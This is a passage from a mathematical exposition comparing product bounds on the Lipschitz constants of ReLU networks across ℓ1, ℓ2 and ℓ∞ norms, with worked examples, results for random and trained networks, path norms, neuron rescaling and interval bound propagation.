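$$\|x\|_{(p,\mathrm{mean})} = \Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n |x_i|^p\Big)^{1/p} = n^{-1/p}\,\|x\|_p.$$

For p = 2 this is the root mean square, and for p = ∞ it is still the largest absolute entry. A vector of ones has size 1 in all these norms, whatever its length. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, the operator norm changes by a factor that depends only on its shape:

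$$\|W\|_{(p,\mathrm{mean})\to(q,\mathrm{mean})} = \frac{n^{1/p}}{m^{1/q}}\,\|W\|_{p\to q}.$$

The table compares the two ways of measuring the widened network, with p = q = 2 in both layers.

| Copies of each neuron | Ordinary ℓ2 factors | Ordinary product | Averaged factors | Averaged product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 and 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 and 2 | 2.83 |
| 100 | 14.1 and 0.141 | 2 | 1.41 and 2 | 2.83 |
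| 10,000 | 141 and 0.0141 | 2 | 1.41 and 2 | 2.83 |

Averaged norms also reverse the order of the ℓp norms. The ℓ1 norm of a vector is at least as large as its ℓ∞ norm, but its mean absolute value is at most its largest absolute entry. A factor that starts from the averaged ℓ1 norm can therefore follow one that ends in ℓ∞ without a correction for the mismatch. With ordinary norms, the correction is n for a layer of n neurons. Averaging moves this factor of n into the norm of the next matrix, which becomes n times the matrix's largest absolute entry.

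Xu and colleagues use these norms to study training rather than robustness to input changes. Their theorem bounds how much the loss can change when the weights change, and the constant in the bound does not depend on the network's width. They use the averaged norms to derive rules for scaling the learning rate, the size of each training step. In their experiments with GPT-2 and LLaMA models, networks of different widths trained best at nearly the same learning rate.

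For a fixed network, averaging does not tighten the bound on sensitivity to inputs. When we multiply the averaged factors, the powers of each hidden width cancel, because the width is in the denominator for one layer and in the numerator for the next. Only the input and output dimensions remain:

$$\text{averaged product} = \frac{d_{\text{in}}^{1/p_0}}{d_{\text{out}}^{1/p_K}} \times \text{ordinary product}.$$

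Measuring the input and output in averaged norms multiplies the bound and the true Lipschitz constant by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. In the table, the input has two entries, so the averaged product, 2.83, is √2 times the ordinary product, 2.

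## How far the product overshoots in each norm

The looseness ratio is the product bound divided by the true Lipschitz constant in the same norm. At a ratio of 10, a certificate based on the product covers a tenth of the radius the true constant would allow. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) calls the product very pessimistic because the bound assumes that the worst directions of consecutive layers line up exactly.

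In wide networks with random weights, misalignment makes the product overshoot far more in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ than in ℓ2, and the difference grows with every layer. Trained networks are harder to judge because most published measurements are in ℓ2.

### Layers that do not line up

The input steps of size at most 1 form a unit ball, which the first weight matrix maps to a set of hidden steps. Multiplying by the next layer's norm amounts to replacing that set with the smallest ball around it. No input step of size at most 1 can cause the hidden steps that are inside this new ball but outside the set.

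For the small network f(x) = ReLU(x1+x2) + ReLU(x1−x2), the first matrix maps the ℓ∞ ball, a square with corners (±1, ±1), to a diamond with corners (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). The smallest ℓ∞ ball around the diamond is the square with corners (±2, ±2), which has twice its area. The row-sum product is 4 because it adds the two entries at the corner (2, 2), which lies outside the diamond. Within the diamond, the entries add up to at most 2, a value reached at (2, 0) and (0, 2).

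The extra area does not always matter. In ℓ1, the same matrix maps the diamond-shaped unit ball to the square with corners (±1, ±1), and the smallest diamond around that square again has twice the area. But the largest coordinate sum over the diamond is 2, and the square also reaches it, at (1, 1). ℓ2 adds no extra area, because the matrix is √2 times an orthogonal matrix and maps the unit disc to a disc.

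For ℓ2 in general, the singular value decomposition describes the alignment. A matrix $W_1$ stretches its first right singular vector by $\sigma_1$ and turns it into the direction of its first left singular vector $u_1$. Suppose the next layer is a single row w, and ignore the activation for now. The true constant and the product are then

$$\|W_1^\top w\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(w\cdot u_i)^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma_1\,\|w\|_2.$$

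They are equal if w points along $u_1$. Otherwise the gap depends on how much of w lies in other directions and how small the singular values are there. If $W_1$ is square and all its singular values are equal, the direction of w makes no difference.

A second small network reverses the ranking of the norms. Let

$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),$$

with weight matrices W1 = [[2, 0], [1, 1]] and W2 = [1, 1]. When both neurons are active, the gradient is (3, 1), and no other region has a larger one in any of the three norms.

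| Norm | Product for g | True constant of g | Looseness ratio for g | Looseness ratio for f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 3 · 1 = 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 2.288 · √2 ≈ 3.236 | √10 ≈ 3.162 | 1.02 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | 2 · 2 = 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The ℓ∞ product is exact because the step (1, 1) changes both hidden sums by 2, the most that either can change. The ℓ2 product is 2% too large because the first left singular vector of W1, about (0.85, 0.53), lies 13 degrees away from (1, 1), the direction that the output layer stretches most. Converting the spectral product to ℓ∞ gives 4.58, so the direct row-sum product is the better ℓ∞ bound for g.

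### When each product is exact

In each linear region of a ReLU network, the matrix of derivatives is

$$J = W_K D_{K-1} W_{K-1} \cdots D_1 W_1,$$

where $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron in layer k and a 0 for every inactive one. The product bound is exact if, in some region, there is an input step that loses nothing on the way through. Every weight matrix must stretch the step it receives by its full operator norm, and every $D_k$ must leave the size of the step unchanged.

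We can check this directly for a network with one hidden layer and one output. Let w be the row of output weights. In each norm, some input must also activate all the neurons in the condition at once.

- In ℓ2, w must be a left singular vector of W1 for the largest singular value.
- In ℓ∞, every neuron with a nonzero output weight must have the same absolute row sum, and it must be the largest. If we multiply each row by its output weight, no column may contain both positive and negative entries.
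- In ℓ1, there must be a column with the largest absolute sum whose nonzero entries all belong to neurons with the largest absolute output weight. Multiplying those entries by the output weights must give numbers of one sign.

The network f fails the ℓ∞ condition because its second column contains 1 and −1. The ℓ1 condition concerns a single input coordinate, so a network with one output can satisfy it more easily.

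The ℓ∞ product is exact at any depth if all weights are nonnegative and all rows of each matrix have the same sum. Raising every input by 1 then raises every neuron in a layer by the same amount, the largest change possible. If the columns of each matrix have equal sums instead, the ℓ1 product is exact.

In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) study chains of square linear layers whose matrices multiply to the identity, so the true Lipschitz constant of each chain is 1. They prove that the product of the layers' ℓ2 norms is also 1 exactly when every matrix has condition number 1, meaning that all its singular values are equal.

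That condition is not enough in the other two norms. A rotation by 45 degrees followed by the reverse rotation has an ℓ2 product of 1, but its row-sum and column-sum products are both √2 · √2 = 2. Unequal scaling loosens the bound equally in all three norms. If the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and the next divides it by 10, while a second coordinate passes through unchanged, the product is 10 in every norm.

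### Losses from the activation function

Even perfectly aligned weights can give a loose bound if the neurons needed to reach it are never active. Kuang and colleagues give the example y = ReLU(1000x) followed by z = ReLU(−1000y). The product is a million, but z is always 0. Every layer has a single neuron, so the product is the same in every norm.

Biases can have a similar effect, since they determine which neurons are active at the same time. Suppose one input feeds n hidden neurons with weight 1, and half the output weights are 1 and half are −1. The product is n in all three norms. If all biases are zero, the neurons cancel and the output is constant. If the neurons with negative output weights switch on later than the others, the slope in between is n/2. Kuang and colleagues prove that biases alone can move the true ℓ2 constant between 0 and a multiple of n while the product stays the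 same.

Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, point to another source of loss, which is that the product must hold for any 1-Lipschitz activation, including one whose slope goes down to −1, while the slope of ReLU is always 0 or 1. The function σ(3x) − σ(x), a case of an example by Kuang and colleagues, has a slope of at most 3 if the slopes of σ lie between 0 and 1, but its slope could reach 4 if those of σ can be as low as −1. The ℓ1 product is also 4, the ℓ2 product is 4.47 and the ℓ∞ product is 6.

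For a single layer followed by ReLU, the row-sum norm always equals the true Lipschitz constant in ℓ∞, because only the neuron with the largest row sum needs to be active. In ℓ1 and ℓ2, several neurons may have to be active together to reach the norm. For example, the layer that maps x to (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) has a true constant of 1 in all three norms, but its weight matrix has row-sum norm 1, spectral norm √2 and column-sum norm 2. Kuang and colleagues show that in ℓ2 the norm is exact for almost every square weight matrix.

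Over several layers, the effects of ReLU and misalignment combine. Scaman and Virmaux calculated the combined effect in ℓ2 when the most stretched output direction of one layer and the most sensitive input direction of the next are independent random unit vectors. The most favourable choice of active neurons keeps only the coordinates where the two vectors agree in sign, and in a wide layer it preserves only 1/π ≈ 0.32 of the stretching. If the largest singular value of each matrix is much larger than the rest, the product is therefore too large by a factor of about π per hidden layer.

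### The true constant of a wide random network

For random networks we can compare the norms more systematically, because mathematicians know how the true constants grow. In an October 2026 revision of their paper, Dirksen and colleagues consider ReLU networks with d inputs, L hidden layers of N neurons each, and one output. (This L is unrelated to $L_p$, which is still a Lipschitz constant.) All biases are zero. The hidden-layer weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation √(2/N), and the output weights have standard deviation 1. This is a variant of He initialisation, a common choice of starting weights for ReLU networks. With it, a hidden layer preserves the squared length of its input on average.

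They prove that, with high probability and for all p at once,

$$L_p(f) \asymp \begin{cases} \sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)} & \text{for } 1 \le p < 2,\\ d^{\,1-1/p}\sqrt{\ln(eL)} & \text{for } 2 \le p \le \infty. \end{cases}$$

The symbol ≍ means that the two sides differ by at most a factor that does not depend on d, L, N or p. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 constants therefore grow like √d, and the ℓ∞ constant grows like d. Depth has little influence. Since ln(eL) = 1 + ln L, going from one hidden layer to a hundred multiplies the formula by about 2.4.

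At a fixed input, the gradient resembles a vector of d independent Gaussian entries. Their absolute values sum to order d, and the vector's Euclidean length is of order √d. By the dual-norm formula, these are lower bounds on the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 Lipschitz constants, respectively. They match the theorem except for the factor that depends on depth.

The ℓ1 constant behaves differently because it depends on the largest single entry of a gradient. At a fixed input this entry is only of order √(ln d), but somewhere in the input space it reaches √d. To prove this, Dirksen and colleagues look at how the output responds to steps in one fixed direction from many starting points. They find M starting points, with ln M of order d·ln(eL), whose responses differ enough to act like separate random draws. The largest of M Gaussian draws is about √(2 ln M), which gives the order √(d·ln(eL)) and explains the dependence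 on depth.

The theorem requires a very wide network, with

$$N \ge C\,d\,L^6\,\ln(eL)$$

for some unspecified constant C. Even if C were 1, a network with 784 inputs and five hidden layers would need about 32 million neurons per layer. The result therefore describes a limiting case, and practical networks are far outside its stated range.

Adding biases cannot lower the true constant below that of the same network without them, so the lower bounds still hold. For biases from a fixed Gaussian distribution, √L + √(ln N) replaces √(ln(eL)) in the upper bound, again for sufficiently wide networks.

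### The products for the same random networks

Dirksen and colleagues determine the true constants but not the products, so the estimates of the products below come from two standard facts about Gaussian matrices. If the entries have standard deviation s, an m×n matrix has spectral norm close to s(√m + √n), and the average absolute value of an entry is s√(2/π).

For an N×N hidden layer, s is √(2/N), so the spectral norm is about √(2/N) · 2√N = 2√2 ≈ 2.83. The entries have an average absolute value of 2/√(πN), so the absolute values in a row or column of N entries sum to about 2√(N/π), which is 36.1 for N = 1024. The norms of the other layers can be calculated the same way, assuming N is much larger than d.

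| Layer | Size | Column-sum norm (ℓ1) | Spectral norm (ℓ2) | Row-sum norm (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | N×d | 2√(N/π) | √2 | 2d/√(πN) |
| Each of the other L−1 hidden layers | N×N | 2√(N/π) | 2√2 | 2√(N/π) |
| Output | 1×N | √(2 ln N) | √N | N√(2/π) |

The largest row sum exceeds the average, by about 8% for a 1024×1024 layer, so the ℓ∞ figures are slightly too low. The spectral estimate agrees with the proofs of Dirksen and colleagues, which use the fact that every hidden layer has spectral norm at most 3 with high probability.

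Here a denotes 2√(N/π). The looseness ratio for each column of the table is the product of its entries divided by the true Lipschitz constant. The last two columns omit constant factors.

| Norm | Product bound | True constant | Looseness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | $\sqrt{2\ln N}\;a^{L}$ | $\sqrt{d\ln(eL)}$ | $\sqrt{\ln N/d}\;a^{L}/\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ |
| ℓ2 | $\sqrt{2N}\,(2\sqrt2)^{L-1}$ | $\sqrt{d\ln(eL)}$ | $\sqrt{N/d}\,(2\sqrt2)^{L-1}/\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ |
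| ℓ∞ | $0.90\,d\sqrt N\,a^{L-1}$ | $d\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ | $\sqrt N\,a^{L-1}/\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ |

All three ratios grow exponentially with depth. Each additional hidden layer multiplies the ratio by about 2.83 in ℓ2, and by 36 in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ if N = 1024. Widening the network increases the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ factor but doesn't change the ℓ2 factor.

In ℓ2, a hidden layer's weights multiply the length of a typical step by √2. ReLU then switches off about half of the neurons, which divides the length by √2, so the step keeps its length. The product has a factor of 2√2 instead. The 2 arises because the weights stretch the direction they stretch most twice as much as a typical one, and the √2 arises because the product treats every neuron as active.

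For ℓ∞, a hidden step can change every neuron by 1 or −1. Each neuron in the next layer then adds 1,024 terms with mixed signs, which mostly cancel and leave a total of typical size √2. The total is 36 only if every sign in the step matches the sign of the corresponding weight. A step can match one row of weights, but most of the other 1,023 rows still give totals of typical size. The following layer's factor of 36 is correct only if all of these totals reach 36 at once.

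Orthogonal weights would reduce the overshoot in ℓ2 but not in the other norms. If each hidden matrix is a random orthogonal matrix times √2, all its singular values are √2, so each layer's factor in the ℓ2 product falls from 2.83 to 1.41. The matrix entries are still approximately Gaussian with standard deviation √(2/N), so the absolute row and column sums remain at about 36.

Even in ℓ2, the product is far too large to be useful for deep random networks. Dirksen and colleagues show that if the network is wide enough, the layers before the output layer together have an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant below a fixed number, whatever the depth. With ten hidden layers, the product for those layers is about 16,000.

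### Converting the spectral product

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the alternative to the direct product $P_\infty$ is the converted bound $\sqrt d\,P_2$. The factor $\sqrt d$ adds almost no looseness here, because the true ℓ∞ constant is also larger than the true ℓ2 constant by about that factor. For ℓ1 perturbations, the converted bound is $P_2$, and the true ℓ1 and ℓ2 constants are of the same order. After conversion, the bounds in all three norms therefore have the same looseness ratio as the ℓ2 product, up to a constant factor.

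Dividing each direct product by the converted one gives

$$\frac{P_\infty}{\sqrt d\,P_2} \approx \frac{2}{\pi}\sqrt d\,\Big(\frac{N}{2\pi}\Big)^{(L-1)/2}, \qquad \frac{P_1}{P_2} \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{\pi}}\,\Big(\frac{N}{2\pi}\Big)^{(L-1)/2}.$$

The table below gives the values of these formulas for 64 inputs and 1,024 neurons per hidden layer. At this size, the approximations can be off by tens of percent.

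| Hidden layers | Direct ℓ∞ product ÷ converted bound | Direct ℓ1 product ÷ converted bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 65 | 38 |
| 3 | 830 | 480 |
| 5 | 135,000 | 79,000 |

With one hidden layer, multiplying the layers' spectral norms and converting the product to ℓ∞ at the end already gives a tighter bound than using the ℓ∞ norm in every layer. With five, using ℓ∞ throughout would make the certified ℓ∞ radius about 135,000 times smaller than converting at the end. These comparisons are between two upper bounds and do not involve the true Lipschitz constant, so they do not depend on the theorem's width condition.

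### Trained networks

Training makes the layers dependent on one another and could in principle align them, but measurements so far suggest that it does so only weakly. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) tracks the singular vectors of neighbouring layers during training in several larger networks, including an LSTM and a transformer. The layers start out unaligned, and some alignment between the leading singular vectors appears early in training, then becomes more diffuse. In the transformer, part of the pattern comes from the query and key matrices, which have no activation function between them.

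Measured gaps between the ℓ2 product and the true constant range from small to extremely large. The largest systematic study, *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023), compares the product with a lower bound on the true constant, the largest gradient norm (or Jacobian norm, for networks with several outputs) over a sample of inputs. The table combines two of the study's results with one from Kuang and colleagues.

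| Network | ℓ2 product | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with two inputs | 389.1 | 144.2, the largest value at a million sampled points | 2.7 |
| Three-layer digit classifier, width 100 | 26.78 | 17.88, a tighter upper bound | 1.5 |
| ResNet50 on ImageNet | – | Largest value on sampled images | about 10^40 |

The ratios mean different things. The tighter bound for the digit classifier comes from ECLipsE, a semidefinite programming method. The true constant may be lower, so the looseness ratio is at least 1.5. For ResNet50, the true constant is at least the sampled value and may be higher, so 10^40 is an upper limit on the looseness ratio. For the two-input classifier, a million points cover the studied square densely enough to make 144.2 a good estimate of the constant there. The training points alone gave 135.8.

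Khromov and Singh think the sampled values are close to the constant that matters in practice. When they mixed the 1,000 ImageNet images where their ResNet18 was steepest, the Jacobian norms less than doubled. But these mixtures lie between real images, while the product bounds the slope at every possible input, so part of the gap could come from steep regions far from the data.

The spread seems to come mainly from depth, as in random networks. The product for ResNet50 was already of order 10^27 before training. That is equivalent to a factor of about 3.5 in each of 50 layers, not far from the 2.83 of a Gaussian hidden layer, though the comparison is loose because ResNet50 also has residual connections and normalisation layers. After training, a gap of 10^40 corresponds to a factor of 6.3 per layer. Kuang and colleagues cite published ratios from about 100 to more than 10^20.

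In Khromov and Singh's two small networks, the ratio of the product to the lower bound did not grow much during training, although they write that the upper and lower bounds drift apart. At width 256, the lower bound grew 63-fold and the product 66-fold, so the ratio rose by about 5%. At width 65,536, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the product only 10-fold, so the ratio fell to a quarter of its initial value. This fall could mean that training adds a few strong, well-aligned directions to a very wide network. Kuang and colleagues argue that the ℓ2 product becomes tight when training penalises it, because a network with spare parameters can lower the product without changing its function much.

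### How much is known about ℓ1 and ℓ∞

Khromov and Singh, Kuang and colleagues, and Syed and Hu all work in ℓ2, so their results don't show how loose the row-sum and column-sum products are in trained networks. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) estimates ℓ∞ constants with semidefinite programming and reports better precision and scalability than earlier tools. Pintore and Després found that the ℓ∞ product overshoots by a factor of roughly 7 on average, but this was in random networks with at most ten neurons per layer.

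Without measurements, we can still ask how much perfect alignment would help. Suppose training has reduced every hidden weight matrix to a single direction, so that layer k has the form $a_k u_k u_{k-1}^\top$ for vectors $u_k$ of length 1 with nonnegative entries. Each layer's output then points exactly where the next layer is most sensitive, all the relevant neurons are active, and the ℓ2 product is exact. The row-sum and column-sum products are both too large by the same factor,

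$$\prod_k \|u_k\|_1\,\|u_k\|_\infty,$$

with one term for each hidden layer. A term equals 1 only if all nonzero entries of $u_k$ are equal. If the entries vary like the absolute values of Gaussian numbers, the term is about 3 for 1,024 neurons. This is much less than in a random network, but it still compounds with depth. With 784 inputs, conversion from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ costs at most a single factor of 28, which four hidden layers at a factor of 3 each would exceed.

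The ℓ∞ norm does better on sparse layers. If each neuron has at most k nonzero incoming weights, its absolute row sum is at most √k times the row's Euclidean length, which never exceeds the spectral norm. The row-sum norm is therefore at most √k times the spectral norm. For a 3×3 convolution that treats each channel separately, k is 9, so the ratio is at most 3 per layer. For an ordinary 3×3 convolution with 256 input channels, k is 2,304 and the limit is 48. The ratio for a trained layer could be anywhere below these limits, and the row-sum norm can even be smaller than the spectral norm, as in a layer that copies one signal to many neurons.

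The missing evidence would take little extra work to collect for networks with a single output, or for the difference between two class scores, because each sampled gradient gives a lower bound in all three norms. The sampling itself can require a lot of computation. Khromov and Singh estimate that computing the Jacobians for all of ImageNet, with 1,000 outputs per image, takes almost as much computation as training the network.

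The ℓ1 results would need the most caution. In the random networks of Dirksen and colleagues, the gradient at one input gives the right order of magnitude for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ constants, apart from a small effect of depth. For ℓ1, it gives √(ln d), where d is the number of inputs, but the true value is of order √d. With 784 inputs and constant factors left out, the gradient gives 2.6 and the true value is 28. Sampled gradients could therefore make the column-sum product look about ten times looser than it is.

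## Absolute-value products and neuron rescaling

The row-sum (ℓ∞) and column-sum (ℓ1) norms of a matrix depend only on the absolute values of its entries, which allows a tighter bound with almost no extra computation. We replace every weight with its absolute value, multiply the matrices, and take the norm of the product. This bound, the absolute-value product, is never larger than the ordinary product bound, and it can be many times smaller when the neurons with large incoming weights have small outgoing ones.

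### One norm at the end

Write |W| for the matrix of absolute values of W, and let

$$M = |W_K|\,|W_{K-1}| \cdots |W_1|.$$

Pintore and Després proved that

$$L_\infty(f) \le \|M\|_\infty \le \|W_K\|_\infty \cdots \|W_1\|_\infty,$$

and that the same holds with ℓ1 in place of ℓ∞.

To prove the first inequality, we repeat the argument for the ordinary product bound but follow each neuron separately. If $h_k(x)$ is the output of layer k, the triangle inequality gives, for any two inputs x and y,

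$$|h_k(x)-h_k(y)| \le |W_k|\,|h_{k-1}(x)-h_{k-1}(y)|,$$

where the absolute values and the inequality apply entry by entry. All the numbers are nonnegative, so we can chain the layers together and get $|f(x)-f(y)| \le M\,|x-y|$. Taking the ℓ∞ or ℓ1 norm of both sides gives the first inequality. The second holds because the norm of a matrix product is at most the product of the norms, and $|W_k|$ has the same row and column sums of absolute values as $W_k$.

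For example, let W1 = [[10, 0], [0, 0.1]] and W2 = [0.1, 10]. The row-sum norms are 10 and 10.1, so the ℓ∞ product is 101. But |W2||W1| = [1, 1], so the absolute-value product is 2. This bound is exact, because the network computes ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2). The ordinary product is too large because it multiplies the incoming weight of the first neuron by the outgoing weight of the second.

### Pushing a vector of ones through the network

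The row sums of a nonnegative matrix M are the entries of M times a vector of ones, so we can compute the ℓ∞ bound without forming M:

1. Start with $u_0$, a vector with a 1 for every input.
2. For each layer in turn, compute $u_k = |W_k|\,u_{k-1}$.
3. Return the largest entry of $u_K$.

Computing the $u_k$ uses each weight once, as computing the row sums does. Entry i of $u_k$ is an upper bound on how much neuron i in layer k can change when each input changes by at most 1. In the example, $u_1$ = (10, 0.1) and $u_2$ = 2. For a convolutional layer, multiplying by |W| means convolving with the absolute values of the kernel, so standard software handles stride and padding.

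If the inputs have different tolerances, we start with the vector of tolerances instead. To bound the gap between two class scores, we again subtract their rows in the last matrix first:

$$L_i \le \sum_j |w_{c,j}-w_{i,j}|\,u_{K-1,j}.$$

For ℓ1 we need column sums, so we start with ones at the output and multiply by $|W_k|^\top$ from the last layer to the first. If the network has a single output, this gives a vector m whose entry $m_j$ bounds the absolute partial derivative with respect to input j everywhere. By the dual-norm formula, one backward pass then covers every ℓp threat model:

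$$L_1 \le \max_j m_j, \qquad L_2 \le \|m\|_2, \qquad L_\infty \le \sum_j m_j.$$

In the example, m = (1, 1), and the three bounds are 1, √2 and 2, which are all exact. In the monotonic networks described earlier, $m_j$ can replace λ for input j, so inputs with little influence need only a small correction.

### A sum over paths

The entry of M for output i and input j is a sum over all paths from that input to that output, where each path contributes the product of the absolute weights along it. If the network has a single output, the ℓ∞ absolute-value product is therefore the sum of these contributions over every path in the network.

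In *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) introduced this sum, now known as the path norm, as a measure of network complexity. They reasoned that large weights into a neuron matter little if only small weights lead out of it.

Adding up the paths one by one would be impractical. A digit classifier with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 4,000 neurons and ten outputs has about 125 billion paths but only 19 million weights. *Path-SGD* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015) rewrites the sum as nested sums, which a single forward pass can compute.

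*Path-SGD* adds up the paths to all outputs, which gives a bound with inputs in ℓ∞ and outputs in ℓ1. To measure the outputs in ℓ∞, we take the largest total for any single output. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) call this a mixed path norm in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* and extend it to networks with biases, skip connections and pooling. Their version also counts paths that start at a bias, which a Lipschitz bound can leave out because biases cancel when we subtract two outputs. A skip connection creates additional paths, so we add the vector entering a residual block to the vector leaving it.

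Gonon and colleagues show that, for networks with max-pooling, the forward pass gives the path norm only if we replace each maximum with a sum. For an ℓ∞ Lipschitz bound we can keep the maximum, because max-pooling is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞. If the entries of u in a 2×2 window are equal, keeping the maximum makes the factor for that layer a quarter of what summing would give.

### Why signs matter in ℓ2

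The entrywise inequality $|f(x)-f(y)| \le M|x-y|$ does not depend on the choice of norm, so $\|M\|_2$ is a valid bound on the ℓ2 constant. But this bound can be larger than the ordinary spectral product, because taking absolute values can raise a spectral norm, as it did from √2 to 2 for the matrix [[1, 1], [−1, 1]].

This matrix is √2 times a rotation, so it stretches every vector by a factor of √2. Ten such layers have a spectral product of 32, while the absolute-value version gives 1,024. For the random 1024×1024 layers of the previous section, taking absolute values raises the spectral norm from about 2.83 to about 36, which removes the advantage of ℓ2 over the other norms.

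$\|M\|_2$ is still worth computing. In the example with weights 10 and 0.1, it is √2, while the spectral product is about 100. Both are valid bounds, so we can use the smaller one.

The "ℓ2 path norm" that *Path-SGD* uses in its experiments is the square root of the sum of the squared path products, and it does not bound the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant. For example, if one input feeds four neurons with weight 1 and the output adds them up, the slope is 4 for positive inputs, but the ℓ2 path norm is 2.

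Mixed norms that depend on signs cause the same difficulty. For networks with one hidden layer, Latorre and colleagues state that the path norm never exceeds the product bound when the inputs are in ℓ∞ and the outputs in ℓ1. Their proof replaces the second layer's ∞→1 norm with the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and the statement can fail with the true norm. For example, if the first matrix is the identity and the second is [[1, 1], [1, −1]], the product bound is 1 · 2 = 2, while the path norm is 4.

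### Neuron rescaling

Neuron rescaling multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any c > 0 and divides its outgoing weights by c. This does not change the function that the network computes, because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z).

Rescaling can greatly change the product bound. In the example, multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight by 0.1 and the second's by 10 turns W1 into the identity and W2 into [1, 1].

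| Norm | Product before rescaling | Product after rescaling | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 100.005 | √2 | √2 |
| ℓ∞ | 101 | 2 | 2 |

For a ReLU network, the absolute-value product is the smallest ℓ∞ product that neuron rescaling can reach. To prove this, let $S_k$ be the diagonal matrix of the scaling factors for layer k, with $S_0$ and $S_K$ equal to the identity because the inputs and outputs keep their scale. The new weight matrices are

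$$W_k' = S_k W_k S_{k-1}^{-1}.$$

The factors are positive, so $|W_k'| = S_k |W_k| S_{k-1}^{-1}$. When we multiply these matrices, each $S_k$ cancels with its inverse, which leaves $M$. Rescaling therefore never changes the absolute-value product, and the ordinary product of every rescaled network is at least $\|M\|_\infty$.

To reach this value, divide the incoming weights of each hidden neuron by its entry in $u_k$. The row sums of a hidden layer are then

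$$|W_k'|\,\mathbf 1 = S_k |W_k|\,u_{k-1} = S_k u_k = \mathbf 1,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. Every hidden layer has row-sum norm 1, and the row sums of the last layer are the entries of $u_K$, the largest of which is $\|M\|_\infty$.

This assumes no hidden neuron has a zero entry in $u_k$. A neuron with a zero entry has no nonzero path from any input, so its output is constant and we can remove it. If we keep it, rescaling may approach the minimum without reaching it. For example, if a single input feeds two neurons with weights 1 and 0, and their output weights are 1 and 5, the product is 6. Shrinking the second neuron's outgoing weight brings the product as close to 1 as we like, but never to 1.

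Neyshabur and colleagues first proved a result of this kind for networks with one output, taking the minimum over all weights that represent a given function. Their proof repeatedly lowers the largest incoming sum in a layer to the second largest and compensates in later layers. *Path-SGD* states the version for rescaling, and Gonon and colleagues extend it to several outputs and more general architectures.

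The same proof works for ℓ1 with the vectors from the backward pass, although the best rescaling for ℓ1 usually differs from the best one for ℓ∞. The rescaled network computes the same function as the original, so any bound for one is valid for the other. We can therefore rescale first and then apply the spectral product or a chain of mixed norms.

Uneven scaling also affects training. The *Path-SGD* experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 neurons. Before training, the researchers picked 2,000 hidden neurons at random and rescaled each by ten times a random number. This left the initial function unchanged, but SGD and AdaGrad, two standard training methods, performed much worse. Path-SGD, whose steps are unaffected by rescaling, produced the same learning curves with and without it.

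### Weighted ℓ∞ norms

We can get the same improvement without touching the weights by changing how we measure the hidden layers. Give each neuron i a positive number $d_i$ and define the weighted ℓ∞ norm

$$\|v\|_d = \max_i \frac{|v_i|}{d_i}.$$

If the input of a layer uses the numbers d and its output uses d′, its operator norm is

$$\max_i \frac{1}{d'_i} \sum_j |W_{ij}|\,d_j.$$

These are the row sums of a rescaled matrix. Choosing $d = u_k$ for each hidden layer makes every factor except the last equal to 1, so the chain gives the absolute-value product. This version works for any entrywise 1-Lipschitz activation, including tanh, for which neuron rescaling would change the network's function.

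Tankman (2026), in *Stability-Constrained Approximation in Spline KANs*, solves a related problem for Kolmogorov–Arnold networks. In these networks, each connection applies its own curve to its input instead of multiplying by a weight, and a neuron adds up the results. The steepest slopes of the curves take the place of the absolute weights. Tankman asks how small we can make the largest layer constant by choosing weighted ℓ∞ norms for the hidden layers, with the input and output norms fixed. For K layers the answer is

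$$\|M\|_\infty^{1/K}.$$

The K layer constants must multiply to at least $\|M\|_\infty$, so the largest of them is at least $\|M\|_\infty^{1/K}$. Tankman reaches this bound by dividing $u_k$ by $\|M\|_\infty^{k/K}$, which spreads the growth evenly across the layers. In the example, both layers then have constant √2.

If every estimated slope is within 1% of the true one, the best layer constant given by the formula is also within 1% of its true value, however deep the network is. The weights $d$ that achieve it are less reliable because their errors can compound from layer to layer.

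Tankman also considers chains that repeat a single matrix, where the absolute-value product can grow far more slowly than the ordinary one. Ten ReLU layers with the matrix [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and no biases have an ordinary product of $2^{10}$ = 1,024. The tenth power of the matrix is [[1, 10], [0, 1]], so the absolute-value product is 11. This bound is exact. Because all the weights are nonnegative, raising two positive inputs by 1 each raises the first output by 11.

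### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation certifies robustness at a particular input. For each neuron, it computes an interval that contains every value the neuron can take while the input stays within an ℓ∞ ball. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes each interval by its centre and half-width. A layer with weight matrix W turns half-widths δ into |W|δ. Applying ReLU to both ends of an interval cannot widen it.

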